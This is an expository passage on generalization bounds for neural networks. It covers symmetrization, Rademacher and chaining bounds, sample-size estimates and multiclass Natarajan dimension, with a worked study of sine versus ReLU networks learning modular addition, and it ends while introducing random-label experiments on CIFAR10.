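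Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, apply the same argument to networks that place an adjustable curve on each connection instead of a fixed function in each unit. They convert these into ordinary networks with piecewise-polynomial units, which at most squares the number of parameters up to a constant. They then use a VC bound to show that, for a small enough fixed error, the number of parameters must grow exponentially with the input dimension D, although some researchers had suggested that these networks avoid such growth. With s = 1, reducing the error to a sixteenth of a fixed threshold requires at least a constant times 2^D parameters. This bound is for the worst case over all functions of the given smoothness, so functions with a simpler structure may need far fewer.

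*Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) uses the bound of order WL·log W in a similar way. It derives conditions under which densely connected ReLU networks with enough input dimensions cannot approximate every function whose slope is at most 1.

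## Turning the count into a bound on the error

On a million sample points, the ReLU network with 601 parameters produces at most 2^15,670 labelings. We cannot substitute this number for |H| in the bound for finite classes, because functions that agree on the sample may have different true errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by comparing the training sample with a second one, an argument called symmetrization.

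### The second sample

Let S be the training sample, and imagine a second sample S′ of n fresh labeled points from the same distribution. Nobody has to collect S′, which textbooks call a ghost sample. Suppose that the true error of some function h in the class differs from its error on S by more than ε. Training may have chosen h by looking at S, but S′ is independent of S, so the error of h on S′ is an average of n independent tosses whose mean is the true error. By Chebyshev's inequality, this average lies within ε/2 of the true error with probability at least 1/2 if n ≥ 2/ε². Whenever it does, the errors of h on S and S′ differ by at least ε/2. Hence

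P(some h has |true error − error on S| > ε) ≤ 2·P(some h has |error on S′ − error on S| ≥ ε/2).

For example, let ε be 0.1 and suppose h is wrong on 2% of the training points but has a true error of 13%. With probability at least 1/2, h is wrong on at least 8% of the second sample, and its error rates on the two samples then differ by at least 6 percentage points.

The right side now depends only on how the functions label 2n points, not on the true error, and there are finitely many such labelings.

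### Random swaps

We pair the i-th point of S with the i-th point of S′, then toss a fair coin for each pair and swap its two points if the coin lands heads. All 2n points are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping does not change their joint distribution. We can therefore draw the 2n points first, hold them fixed, and treat only the coins as random.

With the points fixed, the class produces at most Π(2n) labelings of them. For any one labeling, let dᵢ be 1 if it is wrong only at the S′ point of pair i, −1 if it is wrong only at the S point, and 0 if it is right at both or wrong at both. After the swaps, the labeling's error on S′ minus its error on S is the average of σᵢdᵢ over the n pairs, where each σᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the absolute value of this average is at least ε/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/8).

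The union bound over the labelings multiplies this by Π(2n), and the first step multiplies it by 2. The result is the inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis:

P(some h has |true error − training error| > ε) ≤ 4Π(2n)·exp(−nε²/8).

The condition n ≥ 2/ε² is now unnecessary, because for smaller n the right side is greater than 3 and the inequality holds trivially. Setting the right side equal to δ gives a margin of

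√( 8·(ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis shuffled all 2n points instead of swapping within pairs, and they omitted the calculation of the resulting probability, calling it simple but long. Seldin (2025) gives a shorter calculation in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treating S as n points drawn at random without replacement from the 2n. The error on all 2n points is the average of the errors on the two samples, so if those errors differ by ε/2, each is ε/4 away from the average. Hoeffding's inequality for sampling without replacement bounds the probability of this by exp(−2n(ε/4)²), which is again exp(−nε²/8).

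For large counts, this margin is about four times as wide as the finite-class margin, √(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2n)), with |H| equal to the same count. One factor of 2 comes from replacing ε by ε/2 in the first step. The other comes from dᵢ ranging from −1 to 1, an interval twice as long as the range of a single error.

### Why the count is taken at 2n

Functions that agree on S can have different errors on S′, and so differ in the quantity we are bounding. The union bound also needs a list of labelings that does not depend on the coins. We therefore use the labelings of all 2n points, because the labelings of S can change with each swap.

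When the growth function is polynomial, evaluating it at 2n points instead of n widens the margin of error only slightly. For the network with 601 parameters, the bound on the count grows like n^1,050, so doubling n adds about 1,050 bits to its base-2 logarithm. At a million points, this raises the logarithm from 15,670 to 16,720 bits and widens the margin by about 3%.

The proof fixes the 2n points before it counts, so it still works with the average number of labelings of 2n random points in place of the maximum Π(2n). For a particular distribution, the average can be much smaller. The class sgn(sin(ax)) has infinite VC dimension, but if only a thousand different inputs ever occur, it produces at most 2^1,000 labelings of any sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved that training error converges uniformly to true error for a given distribution if and only if the average of log₂(number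 of labelings), divided by n, tends to zero. Applying this criterion requires knowing the distribution, so most bounds use the growth function instead.

### Fitting random signs

A second route to an error bound gives better constants. Write labels as 1 and −1, and attach a random sign σᵢ to each sample point by tossing a fair coin. The *Rademacher complexity* R of a class is the average, over samples and signs, of the largest value of

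(1/n)·(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ))

that any h in the class attains. It measures how well the class fits pure noise. If the class shatters the sample, some h matches every sign and the value is 1. If the class contains only the two constant functions, R on 100 points is about 0.08.

The expected value of the largest gap, true error minus training error, is at most R. As before, the true error is the average of the error on S′, and the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maximum, so replacing the true error by the error on S′ cannot decrease this expected value. Random swaps then turn the difference into two signed sums, one over S and one over S′, and each contributes at most the Rademacher complexity of the errors. Kakade shows in *Growth Functions and the VC dimension* that this complexity is R/2, because the error at a point with label y is (1 − y·h(x))/2, so the two sums together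 contribute at most R.

Each sum involves only n points, so this argument uses Π(n) instead of Π(2n). To bound R, we fix the sample and treat each labeling as a list a of n entries, each 1 or −1. By Massart's lemma, the expected maximum of (1/n)·Σσᵢaᵢ over N such lists is at most √(2·ln N/n).

To prove the lemma, let M be the maximum of Σσᵢaᵢ over the N lists. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives exp(λ·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)], and this is at most the sum of E[exp(λΣσᵢaᵢ)] over all the lists. The signs are independent, and each contributes a factor (e^λ + e^−λ)/2 ≤ exp(λ²/2), so each of the N terms is at most exp(λ²n/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λn/2. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2·ln N/n), where it equals √(2n·ln N). Dividing by n gives the lemma.

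For the two constant functions on 100 points, the lemma gives 0.118, compared with the true value of about 0.08. For a whole class it gives

R ≤ √( 2·ln Π(n)/n ).

Substituting the closed form (en/v)ᵛ gives Sutherland's bound on the average gap, √(2v·ln(en/v)/n) for n ≥ v. If the class produces all 2ⁿ labelings, the lemma gives an upper bound of 1.18 on R, although R is never more than 1.

The argument so far bounds only the average gap over samples. Changing one sample point changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, and by McDiarmid's inequality such a quantity is rarely far from its average. The notes *Rademacher complexity* use this to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the gap exceeds its average by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). At n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05 that is about 0.0014, so nearly all of the margin comes from the count.

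### Removing the logarithm

Massart's lemma counts every labeling as a separate chance to fit the signs. But a class that produces one labeling usually produces many others that differ from it at only a few points, and so fit the signs almost equally well.

David Haussler's packing bound limits how many labelings can be far apart. As *Shallow Packings in Geometry* (2014) states it, if every two labelings in a collection differ in at least k of the n points, the collection has at most

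e(v+1)·(2en/k)ᵛ

members. For k = 1 this is of order nᵛ, as in the Sauer–Shelah lemma. If k is a fixed fraction of n, such as a tenth, n cancels and the number stays bounded however large the sample becomes. An earlier bound by Richard Dudley had an extra power of a logarithm.

*Chaining* uses this at every scale. Each labeling is approximated by a representative that differs from it on at most a quarter of the points, then by one that differs on at most a sixteenth, and so on. The labeling is the coarsest representative plus a series of corrections. The correction at step j changes a fraction of about 4⁻ʲ of the points, so its vector of changes has Euclidean length of order 2⁻ʲ√n. Massart's bound on the expected maximum is proportional to that length. By Haussler's bound, the number of possible corrections at step j is at most (C·4ʲ) raised to a power of order v, for a constant C. Step j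 therefore adds on the order of 2⁻ʲ·√(vj/n), and the sum over all j is a constant times √(v/n).

Haussler's bound removes the factor √(ln n). With only the Sauer–Shelah bound, each step could involve up to about nᵛ labelings, and the factor would remain at every scale. *Theoretical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same comparison, but its formula for the logarithm of Haussler's bound omits a factor of v.

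*II. High Dimensional Estimation under Weak Moment Assumptions* (2020) states the result as R ≤ L·√(v/n) for an absolute constant L, without giving its value. Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, gives a version of chaining with explicit constants:

R ≤ 4α + 12·∫ √( ln N(s)/n ) ds, with the integral from α to infinity, for any α ≥ 0.

N(s) is the number of functions needed to come within root-mean-square distance s of every function in the class. Applying this to the errors, with Haussler's bound and α = 0, gives an expected gap of at most about 45·√(v/n) when v is large. *Fully explicit large deviation inequalities for empirical processes* (2015) gives a constant of 31.858 for classes of sets that each have probability at most 1/2.

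These constants make the refinement useless for numerical guarantees. Even with 31.858, the bound is smaller than √(2v·ln(en/v)/n) only when n exceeds about 10^220 times v. The refinement matters for theory because it shows that the logarithm in the general bound is an artifact of the proof and that the worst gap shrinks like √(v/n).

### Faster rates when the training error is small

As with finite classes, the margin shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to logarithms, if training finds a function with no errors on the sample. The swapping argument shows why. Suppose h has a true error above ε but makes no mistakes on S. For n ≥ 8/ε, it makes at least εn/2 mistakes on S′ with probability at least 1/2. Now fix the 2n points and consider a labeling that is wrong at r of them, with r ≥ εn/2. For S to contain none of these mistakes, the coin of each of the r pairs involved must put the wrong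 point in S′, which has probability 2⁻ʳ. (If both points of a pair are wrong, it is impossible.) Therefore

P(some h has no training errors but true error above ε) ≤ 2Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2),

and with probability at least 1 − δ, every function without training errors has a true error of at most (2/n)·(log₂Π(2n) + log₂(2/δ)).

The same argument also covers functions that make a few mistakes on the sample. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) uses coin-flip swaps and the growth function at twice the sample size to show that, on a large enough sample of n points, every function whose true error is at least ε makes more than εn/4 mistakes.

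For training errors of any size, we can refine Hoeffding's inequality. A labeling with r mistakes among the 2n points has at most r pairs with dᵢ ≠ 0. The exponent nε²/8 then improves to n²ε²/(8r), which is ten times larger if the labeling is wrong on 5% of the points. Dividing the gap by the square root of the true error makes use of this:

P(some h has (true error − training error)/√(true error) > t) ≤ 4Π(2n)·exp(−nt²/4).

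Bartlett and Lugosi (1998), in *An inequality for uniform deviations of sample averages from their means*, credit this inequality to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and its present constants to Anthony and Shawe-Taylor. To solve it for the true error, let A = 4·(ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ))/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

true error ≤ training error + A/2 + √( A·(training error) + A²/4 ).

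With no training errors, this is just A. With a large training error, the square root dominates and the margin again shrinks like 1/√n.

Bartlett and Lugosi extend the inequality to losses that take any value between 0 and 1. They find that training comes within ε of L*, the true error of the best function in the class, when the number of examples is of order (L*/ε² + 1/ε) times the logarithm of the count. For ε = 0.01, the sum in parentheses is 100 if the class contains a perfect function and 2,100 if its best function is wrong 20% of the time. They note that for some distributions nothing better is possible.

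*Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* (2007) proves fast rates by using random signs to measure the complexity only of functions whose variance is at most some τ. For classes of VC type, this local complexity is at most a constant times the larger of √(vτ·ln(1/τ)/n) and v·ln(1/τ)/n, so it falls as τ falls. Because a function that is almost always right has errors of small variance, the error can be bounded by the value of τ at which the local complexity equals τ, which is of order v/n times a logarithm.

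### How many examples a network needs

Baum and Haussler combined a relative inequality of this kind with their count for threshold networks. For a network with W weights and N units, suppose the number of training examples is at least

(32W/ε)·ln(32N/ε),

and training gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of them right. Then with probability at least 1 − 8·exp(−1.5W), the network is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new examples. They point out that this grows like 1/ε, while an earlier bound by Luc Devroye grew like 1/ε².

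"What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?" also gives a rule of thumb of W/ε examples, which it credits to Bernard Widrow and describes as working fairly well in practice. For a network with W = 601 weights and N = 51 nodes, and a target error of ε = 0.1, the paper's formula, (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε), requires about 1.87 million examples and the rule of thumb about 6,000. The ratio between them is 32 ln(16,320) ≈ 310.

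Baum and Haussler called the constant 32 an overestimate and did not try hard to reduce it. Reducing it closes only a small part of the gap. If we put the exact halfspace counts into their inequality, ask for 95% confidence and solve numerically, the requirement falls to about 1.15 million examples, still 190 times the rule of thumb. Using the relative inequality matters much more. If we instead use 4Π(2n)·exp(−nε²/8) to bound the true error by 10% when the training error is 5%, we need a margin of ε = 0.05, which takes about 28.7 million examples for the same network.

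The formula for threshold networks does not apply directly to ReLU units, but the count for a ReLU network with one hidden layer has the same form. For the network with 601 parameters, 1,050 replaces W, and the sample size becomes about 3.26 million.

Baum and Haussler also considered networks in which training sets many weights to zero. If the full network has E′ connections, of which training keeps some, W counts only what remains, and E′ enters inside the logarithm:

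(32W/ε)·ln(32NE′/ε).

Suppose a threshold network with 550 connections keeps 149 of them and all 51 thresholds, so that W falls from 601 to 200. The requirement falls from 1.87 million to about 1.02 million. This is proportionally less than the fall in W because the bound also includes the number of ways to choose which connections to keep.

A general theorem gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn a class of VC dimension v. For any learning algorithm that uses fewer than (v − 1)/(32ε) examples, there is a distribution that some function in the class labels perfectly, but on which the algorithm has at least a 1% chance of choosing a function with error above ε. The threshold network shatters 500 points, so at ε = 0.1 it needs at least 156 examples. With perfect training and exact counts, the upper bound for this network is about 178,000. The rule of thumb lies between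 these bounds, but the theory does not prove it. The lower bound also concerns the worst distribution, while trained networks usually face easier ones.

### Error bounds for the network with 601 parameters

The table gives upper bounds on true error minus training error for the ReLU network with 10 inputs and 50 hidden units. Each bound holds with 95% confidence and uses the exact halfspace counts. The last two columns apply to networks that reach the stated training error.

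| Sample size n | 4Π(2n)·exp(−nε²/8) | Random signs and Massart's lemma | Relative inequality, 5% training error | Swapping bound, no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.32 | 1.11 | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.077 | 0.033 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.004 |

At 10,000 points every entry is more than 1, so all four bounds are vacuous, even though the sample has more than 16 points per parameter. The count alone suggests this, since its base-2 logarithm is 8,672 out of a possible 10,000.

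Reducing the gap between training and true error to 0.1 takes about 11.3 million points with the first inequality and 2.35 million with Massart's lemma. If the network makes no training errors, about 298,000 points guarantee a true error of at most 10%. At a million points, the relative inequality gives a tighter bound than Massart's lemma whenever the training error is below about 33%, so it is the better choice for most trained classifiers.

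Depth makes the bounds worse. For a network with two hidden layers of 50 units and 3,151 parameters, the layered count at a million points is 103,284 bits, so Massart's lemma bounds the expected gap by 0.38, compared with 0.15 for the shallow network. Chaining does not help at these sizes. Its bound, 31.858·√(v/n), would be 0.71 at a million points even if the shallow network's VC dimension v were only 500, the smallest value the constructions allow.

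### Measurability

All of these proofs assume that the event "some function in the class behaves badly" has a probability, which is not guaranteed for an uncountable class. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assumed that the relevant quantities were measurable, and Baum and Haussler put the assumption in a footnote. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) checked a form of Dudley's chaining theorem in the proof assistant Lean and report in *AI4SLT* that textbooks routinely leave such conditions implicit.

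Gupta gives an example in which the swapping event is not a Borel set, although the class has VC dimension 1. Let A be a set of real numbers that is the image of a Borel set under a measurable map but is not itself Borel. The class contains the function that is 0 everywhere and, for each a in A, the function that is 1 only at a. Suppose every correct label is 0, and take one training point x and one second-sample point y. Some function is right at x and wrong at y exactly when y is in A and differs from x. If the set of pairs (x, y) that meet this condition were Borel, A would be too.

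The event still has a well-defined probability, because every set of this kind differs from a Borel set only by a set of probability zero. Gupta's Lean-checked theorem for ReLU networks uses this fact. The theorem assumes that the correct label is a function of the input, but it also applies to noisy labels if we treat each pair (x, y) as a single input, the network's error on that pair as the output, and 0 as the correct label for every pair.

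For ReLU networks, an elementary argument also shows that the swapping event is measurable. For any weights and any finite set of points, lowering the output bias slightly makes every output that is exactly zero negative without changing any labels. We can then round all the weights to nearby rational numbers, again without changing any labels. Networks with rational weights therefore produce every labeling that networks with real weights do. There are only countably many networks with rational weights, so the swapping event is a countable union of Borel sets.

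Another Lean development, *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), proves the bound through random signs, including McDiarmid's inequality and Massart's lemma. It first treats countable classes, then extends the result to uncountable classes whose outputs vary continuously with the weights. A ReLU classifier's labels jump between 0 and 1 as the weights change, so the extension does not cover these classifiers directly. The countable version does cover every network that a computer can store, because stored weights are rational numbers.

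## More than two classes: a bound for networks that learn modular addition

The bounds so far apply to classifiers that choose between two labels, but many networks choose among more, such as the ten digits or the thousands of tokens in a language model's vocabulary. With p labels, the growth function Π(n) is still the largest number of labelings that the class produces on n points, now out of pⁿ possible labelings. The swapping argument still works because it uses only whether each prediction is right or wrong, and functions that label all 2n points identically are wrong on the same points. However, the definition of shattering and the lemma that depends on it need replacing.

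### The Natarajan dimension

Requiring a class to produce all pⁿ labelings of n points is too strict a definition of shattering. Under it, the class that assigns 0 and 1 freely but never uses the label 2 would have dimension 0, even though it produces 2ⁿ labelings. In 1989, B. K. Natarajan proposed a weaker requirement. A class shatters a set in Natarajan's sense if we can choose two different labels for each point, possibly a different pair at each point, such that the class produces every labeling that uses one of the two chosen labels at each point. The *Natarajan dimension* N is the size of the largest such set. With only two labels, the pair must be 0 and 1, so N equals the VC dimension. The class that never uses the label 2 has infinite Natarajan dimension.

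Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, state the multiclass form of the Sauer–Shelah lemma as Π(n) ≤ (enp)^(2N) and credit it to Haussler and Long. The induction on the sample size gives a sharper version. Remove one point x. Each labeling of the other n − 1 points extends to x in one or more ways, and we count one extension for each. If a labeling extends in j ways, the other j − 1 extensions number at most j(j−1)/2, the number of pairs of labels that x can take. For a fixed pair of labels a and b, the labelings that extend with both cannot shatter N points, because adding x with candidates a and b would give a shattered set of N + 1. With c = p(p−1)/2 pairs of labels, the bound for n points and dimension N is therefore the bound for n − 1 points plus c times the bound for n − 1 points and dimension N − 1. This recursion gives

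Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + c·C(n,1) + c²·C(n,2) + … + c^N·C(n,N).

For two labels, c is 1 and the sum is Φ(n,v). For three labels, ten points and N = 3, the sum is 3,676, out of 59,049 possible labelings. The closed form is much looser. For halfspaces on 10 inputs and 1,000 points, it gives 273 bits, compared with 84.3 bits for Φ(1000, 11).

### Counting comparisons between scores

A network with p labels usually computes one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score. The signs of the p(p−1)/2 differences between scores determine the prediction. With three labels, the prediction is label 1 if s₁ − s₂ and s₁ − s₃ are both positive, whatever the sign of s₂ − s₃. The number of labelings of n points is therefore at most the number of sign patterns of n·p(p−1)/2 differences, which Warren's bound limits if the differences are polynomials in the weights. As with the VC dimension, the Natarajan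 dimension N is at most the largest n for which the bound on the number of labelings is at least 2ⁿ.

Jin (2023), in *Upper bounds on the Natarajan dimensions of some function classes*, also compares scores in pairs, for networks of threshold, linear and ReLU units. The resulting bound is of order pW², where W is the number of weights below the output layer. The factor p appears because Jin raises a growth function to a power proportional to the number of labels. Treating all the score differences as polynomials in one shared set of weights avoids this. Extra labels then add only their output weights and more polynomials, and the number of polynomials affects the bound only through a logarithm.

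For linear predictors, the pairwise count can give a bound well above the true dimension. Each label has a weight vector with d entries, and the predicted label is the one whose vector has the largest inner product with x. Adding the same vector to all the weight vectors changes no prediction, so there are d(p−1) free weights. Liu and Li (2026), in *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors*, prove that if no two labels share a weight vector, the dimension is exactly d(p−1) − 1 for d and p of at least 3. For the lower bound, they place the weight vectors at the corners of a polytope. For each edge, there are inputs at which the labels at its two ends tie for the highest score, and a small change to the weights can break all the chosen ties in any combination. A topological argument shows that no larger set of points can be shattered. With three labels and d = 3,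 the exact dimension is 5. The pairwise count has three differences per point, each linear in six free weights, so it gives at most Φ(3n, 6) sign patterns. That stays above 2ⁿ up to n = 29, so counting only shows that the dimension is at most 29.

### Networks that add modulo p

Tianlong Huang and Zhiyuan Li carry out the whole procedure for a small network in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*. The network must add m numbers, each chosen at random from 0 to p − 1, and output the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Its input x lists how often each number occurs, but not the order of the numbers. With p = 5, the numbers 1, 4 and 4 become (0, 1, 0, 0, 2), and the correct label is 4, the remainder when 9 is divided by 5.

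The network has one hidden layer of k units without biases. Its scores are B·σ(Ax), where A is the k-by-p matrix of hidden weights, B is the p-by-k matrix of output weights, and σ is either ReLU or the sine function. The network has W = 2kp weights. If two labels tie for the highest score, the prediction counts as wrong.

Two sine units are enough to add modulo p without error. Let S be the sum of the m numbers. In the first unit, the number r has weight 2πr/p, so the unit outputs sin(2πS/p), which depends only on the remainder of S modulo p. The second unit adds π/(2m) to each weight. The counts in x add up to m, so this shifts the unit's input by π/2, and it outputs cos(2πS/p). If label q has output weights sin(2πq/p) and cos(2πq/p), its score is cos(2π(S−q)/p), which is highest when q is the remainder.

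ReLU networks do worse here. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number scales every score equally and leaves the prediction unchanged. The inputs for 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 are proportional, so the network must give both the same label, and for p > 3 at least one is wrong. Huang and Li also prove that perfect addition of m numbers takes at least (m−p)/(p+2) ReLU units, which is a restriction only when m > p.

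### The count for ReLU units

The count for ReLU units has two stages. Each hidden unit is a homogeneous halfspace on p inputs, so the k units have at most (2·Φ(n−1, p−1))^k activation patterns. Once we fix the patterns, every score is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights. We cannot absorb the output weights into the hidden ones, as we did for a network with one output, because each hidden unit now feeds p scores. Warren's bound for n·p(p−1)/2 polynomials of degree 2 in 2kp variables gives

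Π(n) ≤ (2·Φ(n−1, p−1))^k · 2·(en(p−1)/k)^(2kp), for n(p−1) ≥ 4k.

Huang and Li use Warren's bound for both stages, which gives the same order. Setting the count equal to 2ⁿ bounds the Natarajan dimension by a constant times kp·log(kp), which is of order W up to a logarithmic factor.

For real-valued inputs, this order is correct up to logarithms, because a network with p labels can imitate a network with two. If a two-label network outputs t, we give labels 1 and 2 the scores t and −t and every other label the score 0. The Natarajan dimension of the p-label networks is then at least the VC dimension of the two-label networks. The printed proof gives every label except the first the score 0, which causes ties when there are three or more labels.

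### Why whole-number inputs make sine units countable

The class sgn(sin(ax)) still has infinite VC dimension when x must be a whole number. The binary digits of a/(2π) determine the signs at x = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, much as decimal digits determine the signs at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

Limiting the size of x limits how many digits the points can be used to read. For whole numbers up to a million, the 20 points 1, 2, 4, …, 524,288 are shattered, so the VC dimension is at least 20. For an upper bound, adding 2π to a changes nothing when x is whole, so a only needs to run from 0 to 2π. Over that range, sin(ax) is zero at 2x values of a, so n points up to a million give at most 2n million such values. These values and the gaps between them produce at most 4n million labelings, which is less than 2ⁿ at n = 27. The VC dimension is therefore between 20 and 26.

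Huang and Li extend this idea to networks. By the addition formulas, the sine of a sum of angles is a polynomial in the sines and cosines of the separate angles. For instance, sin(2α + β) = 2·sin α·cos α·cos β + (cos²α − sin²α)·sin β, which has degree 3. In the modular-addition network the counts add up to m, so each hidden unit's output is a polynomial of degree at most m in the sines and cosines of its weights. We treat these sines and cosines as 2kp independent variables, which can only increase the count. Together with the kp output weights, there are 3kp variables, and every difference of scores is a polynomial of degree at most m + 1. Warren's bound then gives

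Π(n) ≤ 2·(en(p−1)(m+1)/(3k))^(3kp).

The Natarajan dimension is again of order W up to logarithms, and m appears only inside the logarithm. With two sine units, p = 97 and m = 3, the network has 388 weights, and the count gives an upper bound of about 12,200 on the dimension. The same method covers units such as the sigmoid, e^t/(e^t + 1), because for whole-number inputs the exponentials become polynomials in new variables.

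### From the count to an error bound

By a standard theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap between training error and true error is at most a constant times √((N·ln p + ln(1/δ))/n). When N is of order kp, this bound is of order √(kp/n), up to logarithms. For a fixed number of sine units, the number of examples it requires grows like p.

Two changes improve this bound. First, it needs only the p − 1 comparisons between the correct label's score and the others, because these determine whether the prediction is right. The graph dimension measures the capacity of a class by its patterns of right and wrong predictions, and Jin reports that it is at most 4.67·log₂p times the Natarajan dimension. Second, two sine units can fit any sample of this task perfectly, so the faster-shrinking bound for networks with no training errors applies. For p = 97, the table shows how many examples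 guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every network with two sine units that fits them all has a true error of at most 10%.

| Numbers added, m | Different inputs | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156,849 | 241,000 |
| 5 | 79,208,745 | 249,000 |
| 20 | about 1.4 × 10²² | 271,000 |

For m = 3 the guarantee means very little, because after 241,000 random examples the next random input is already in the sample about 79% of the time, and a lookup table would do almost as well. For m = 20 a lookup table is useless, so the bound shows that the network has learned the rule.

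A learner that treats all labels alike needs at least order p training examples, because it can only guess among labels it has never seen. Such learners include common methods such as Adam with randomly initialized output weights. After 125 examples with p = 97, about 27 labels are still missing on average, so the average error is at least 26%. Huang and Li conclude that order p is optimal up to logarithmic factors. This result concerns growth rates, and for p = 97 the lower and upper bounds still differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

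### Very wide networks

The count grows with k, so it gives no useful bound for networks with far more weights than examples. For these, Huang and Li use the *score margin*, the correct label's score minus the highest other score. Multiplying all the output weights by ten multiplies the score margin by ten without changing any prediction, so they divide the margin by a measure of the size of the weights. For sine networks, this measure is the largest sum of absolute output weights for any label. If the smallest normalized margin on the training set is at least a fixed constant, the true error is at most of order p/√n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the network's width.

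The bound does not depend on the width because each score is a weighted sum of sines. If the absolute values of these weights add up to at most 1, the sum fits random signs no better than the best single sine unit. A single unit has p weights, each of which can be restricted to values between −π and π, so chaining bounds its Rademacher complexity by order √(p/n) up to logarithmic factors. Combining the p scores multiplies the bound by another factor of √p.

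The network with two sine units has a normalized margin of only about 0.0015 for p = 97, because neighboring labels have almost equal scores. A network with 2p units can use all p frequencies, which gives the correct label a score of p and every other label a score of 0. Its normalized margin is at least 0.7, so in this analysis a wider network can have a better guarantee.

The corresponding theorem for ReLU networks is far weaker. Its bound contains the factor m^(1.5m+2.5)·6.34^m, which is about 557,000 for m = 3, and the theorem assumes about 30 million hidden units when p = 97. Huang and Li attribute this weakness to their explicit construction, in which ReLU units approximate trigonometric functions, and observe that trained ReLU networks reach much larger margins with fewer units. So the two theorems do not prove that wide ReLU networks generalize worse.

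### Sine and ReLU units in experiments

The experiments compare sine and ReLU networks of the same width on the same data, over three random seeds, with 10,000 test examples for each length. Training ran for up to 300,000 passes through the data. In the first set of experiments, the networks had fewer weights than the largest samples could support, and the tasks included adding two numbers modulo 307 and four numbers modulo 53. Sine networks had higher test accuracy at every matched width and sample size, and their lead grew as the width shrank, until training began to fail. Narrower networks of both types generalized better as long as they could still fit the data, which agrees with a bound that grows with k.

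The bounds do not explain why sine units performed better. The count of labelings has the same order for both kinds of unit, and the lower bound on ReLU width is trivial for sums this short. A plausible reason is that a few sine units can represent the rule, whereas ReLU networks need more units to fit the same data.

For very wide networks, Huang and Li varied the weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. Moderate decay raised both the normalized margins and the test accuracy, but too much decay made training fail. They measured the margin at the 0.5th percentile of the training examples instead of the minimum, which a few outliers often determine.

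Sine and ReLU networks differed most clearly on sums longer than any in training. Networks with 1,024 hidden units were trained on sums of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 numbers, then tested on sums of up to 811 numbers. With 8,000 or more training examples, sine networks were perfect on the training lengths and nearly perfect on much longer sums. ReLU networks did poorly even on the training lengths and fell to chance, about 1% for p = 97, on long sums. Each reported accuracy is the best over seven settings of weight decay, which favors both kinds of network. The ReLU networks also had no biases, so by the scaling argument they could not fit all these lengths perfectly. When adding three numbers modulo 97, a small Transformer, which reads the numbers in order, also needed fewer examples with sine units than with ReLU or GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

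### Models that answer in several steps

A language model produces many tokens before its answer, so its whole output can be treated as one label out of a huge number. Hanneke and colleagues study models that append one bit at a time and give the T-th bit as the answer. Let v be the VC dimension of the class of single-step rules. Starting from n prompts, the rules can reach at most n(2^T − 1) different strings, and a rule's outputs on those strings determine all its answers. The Sauer–Shelah lemma therefore bounds the number of labelings by Φ(n(2^T − 1), v), which gives a VC dimension of order at most vT for the T-step answers. One class that reaches this order consists of rules that each store an infinite sequence of bits, output the next bit if the text so far matches the beginning of the sequence, and output 0 otherwise. This class has v = 1, and its T-step answers have VC dimension exactly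 T. For T = 10, the counting argument gives an upper bound of 13. Hanneke and colleagues prove that nearly every growth rate between constant and linear in T occurs for some class. If the strings the rules generate branch in only a limited way, a Sauer-type lemma for trees replaces 2^T by a power of T, and the VC dimension grows at most like log T. If the training examples show all the intermediate bits, the number of examples needed does not depend on T. Counting labelings had left a factor of log T in that case, which Hanneke and colleagues removed by reconstructing a correct rule from a small part of the sample.

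## Checking whether the bound says anything about a trained network

A bound from the growth function is informative only if the logarithm of the count is much smaller than the number of examples. By Massart's lemma, the expected gap between true and training error is at most √(2·ln Π(n)/n). This is below a target g only if

log₂Π(n) < 0.72·g²·n.

The bound is below 1 only if the count in bits is less than 72% of n, below 0.5 only if the count is less than 18% of n, and below 0.1 only if it is less than 0.72%. For the network with 601 parameters, the count is 87% of n at 10,000 points and 1.6% at a million.

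If a network can fit every labeling of its sample, then Π(n) = 2ⁿ, and any bound that uses only n and Π(n) is the same for this network as for the class of all functions. Such a bound cannot guarantee low error on new points, because for any sample the class of all functions contains one that is right on every sample point and wrong everywhere else. A sharper count would not help, because 2ⁿ is already exact.

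A better proof cannot help either if the class shatters many more than n points. Suppose the class shatters 100n points, D is uniform on them, and every correct label is 0. A sample of n draws contains at most n of these points, so some function in the class outputs 0 on the sample and 1 on the other points. This function makes no training errors but has true error at least 0.99. A margin that holds for every distribution and every function in the class must therefore be at least 0.99.

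### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary image classifiers are in this situation. They took CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks on the result without changing the training settings. The table shows runs without regularizers (techniques meant to prevent overfitting).

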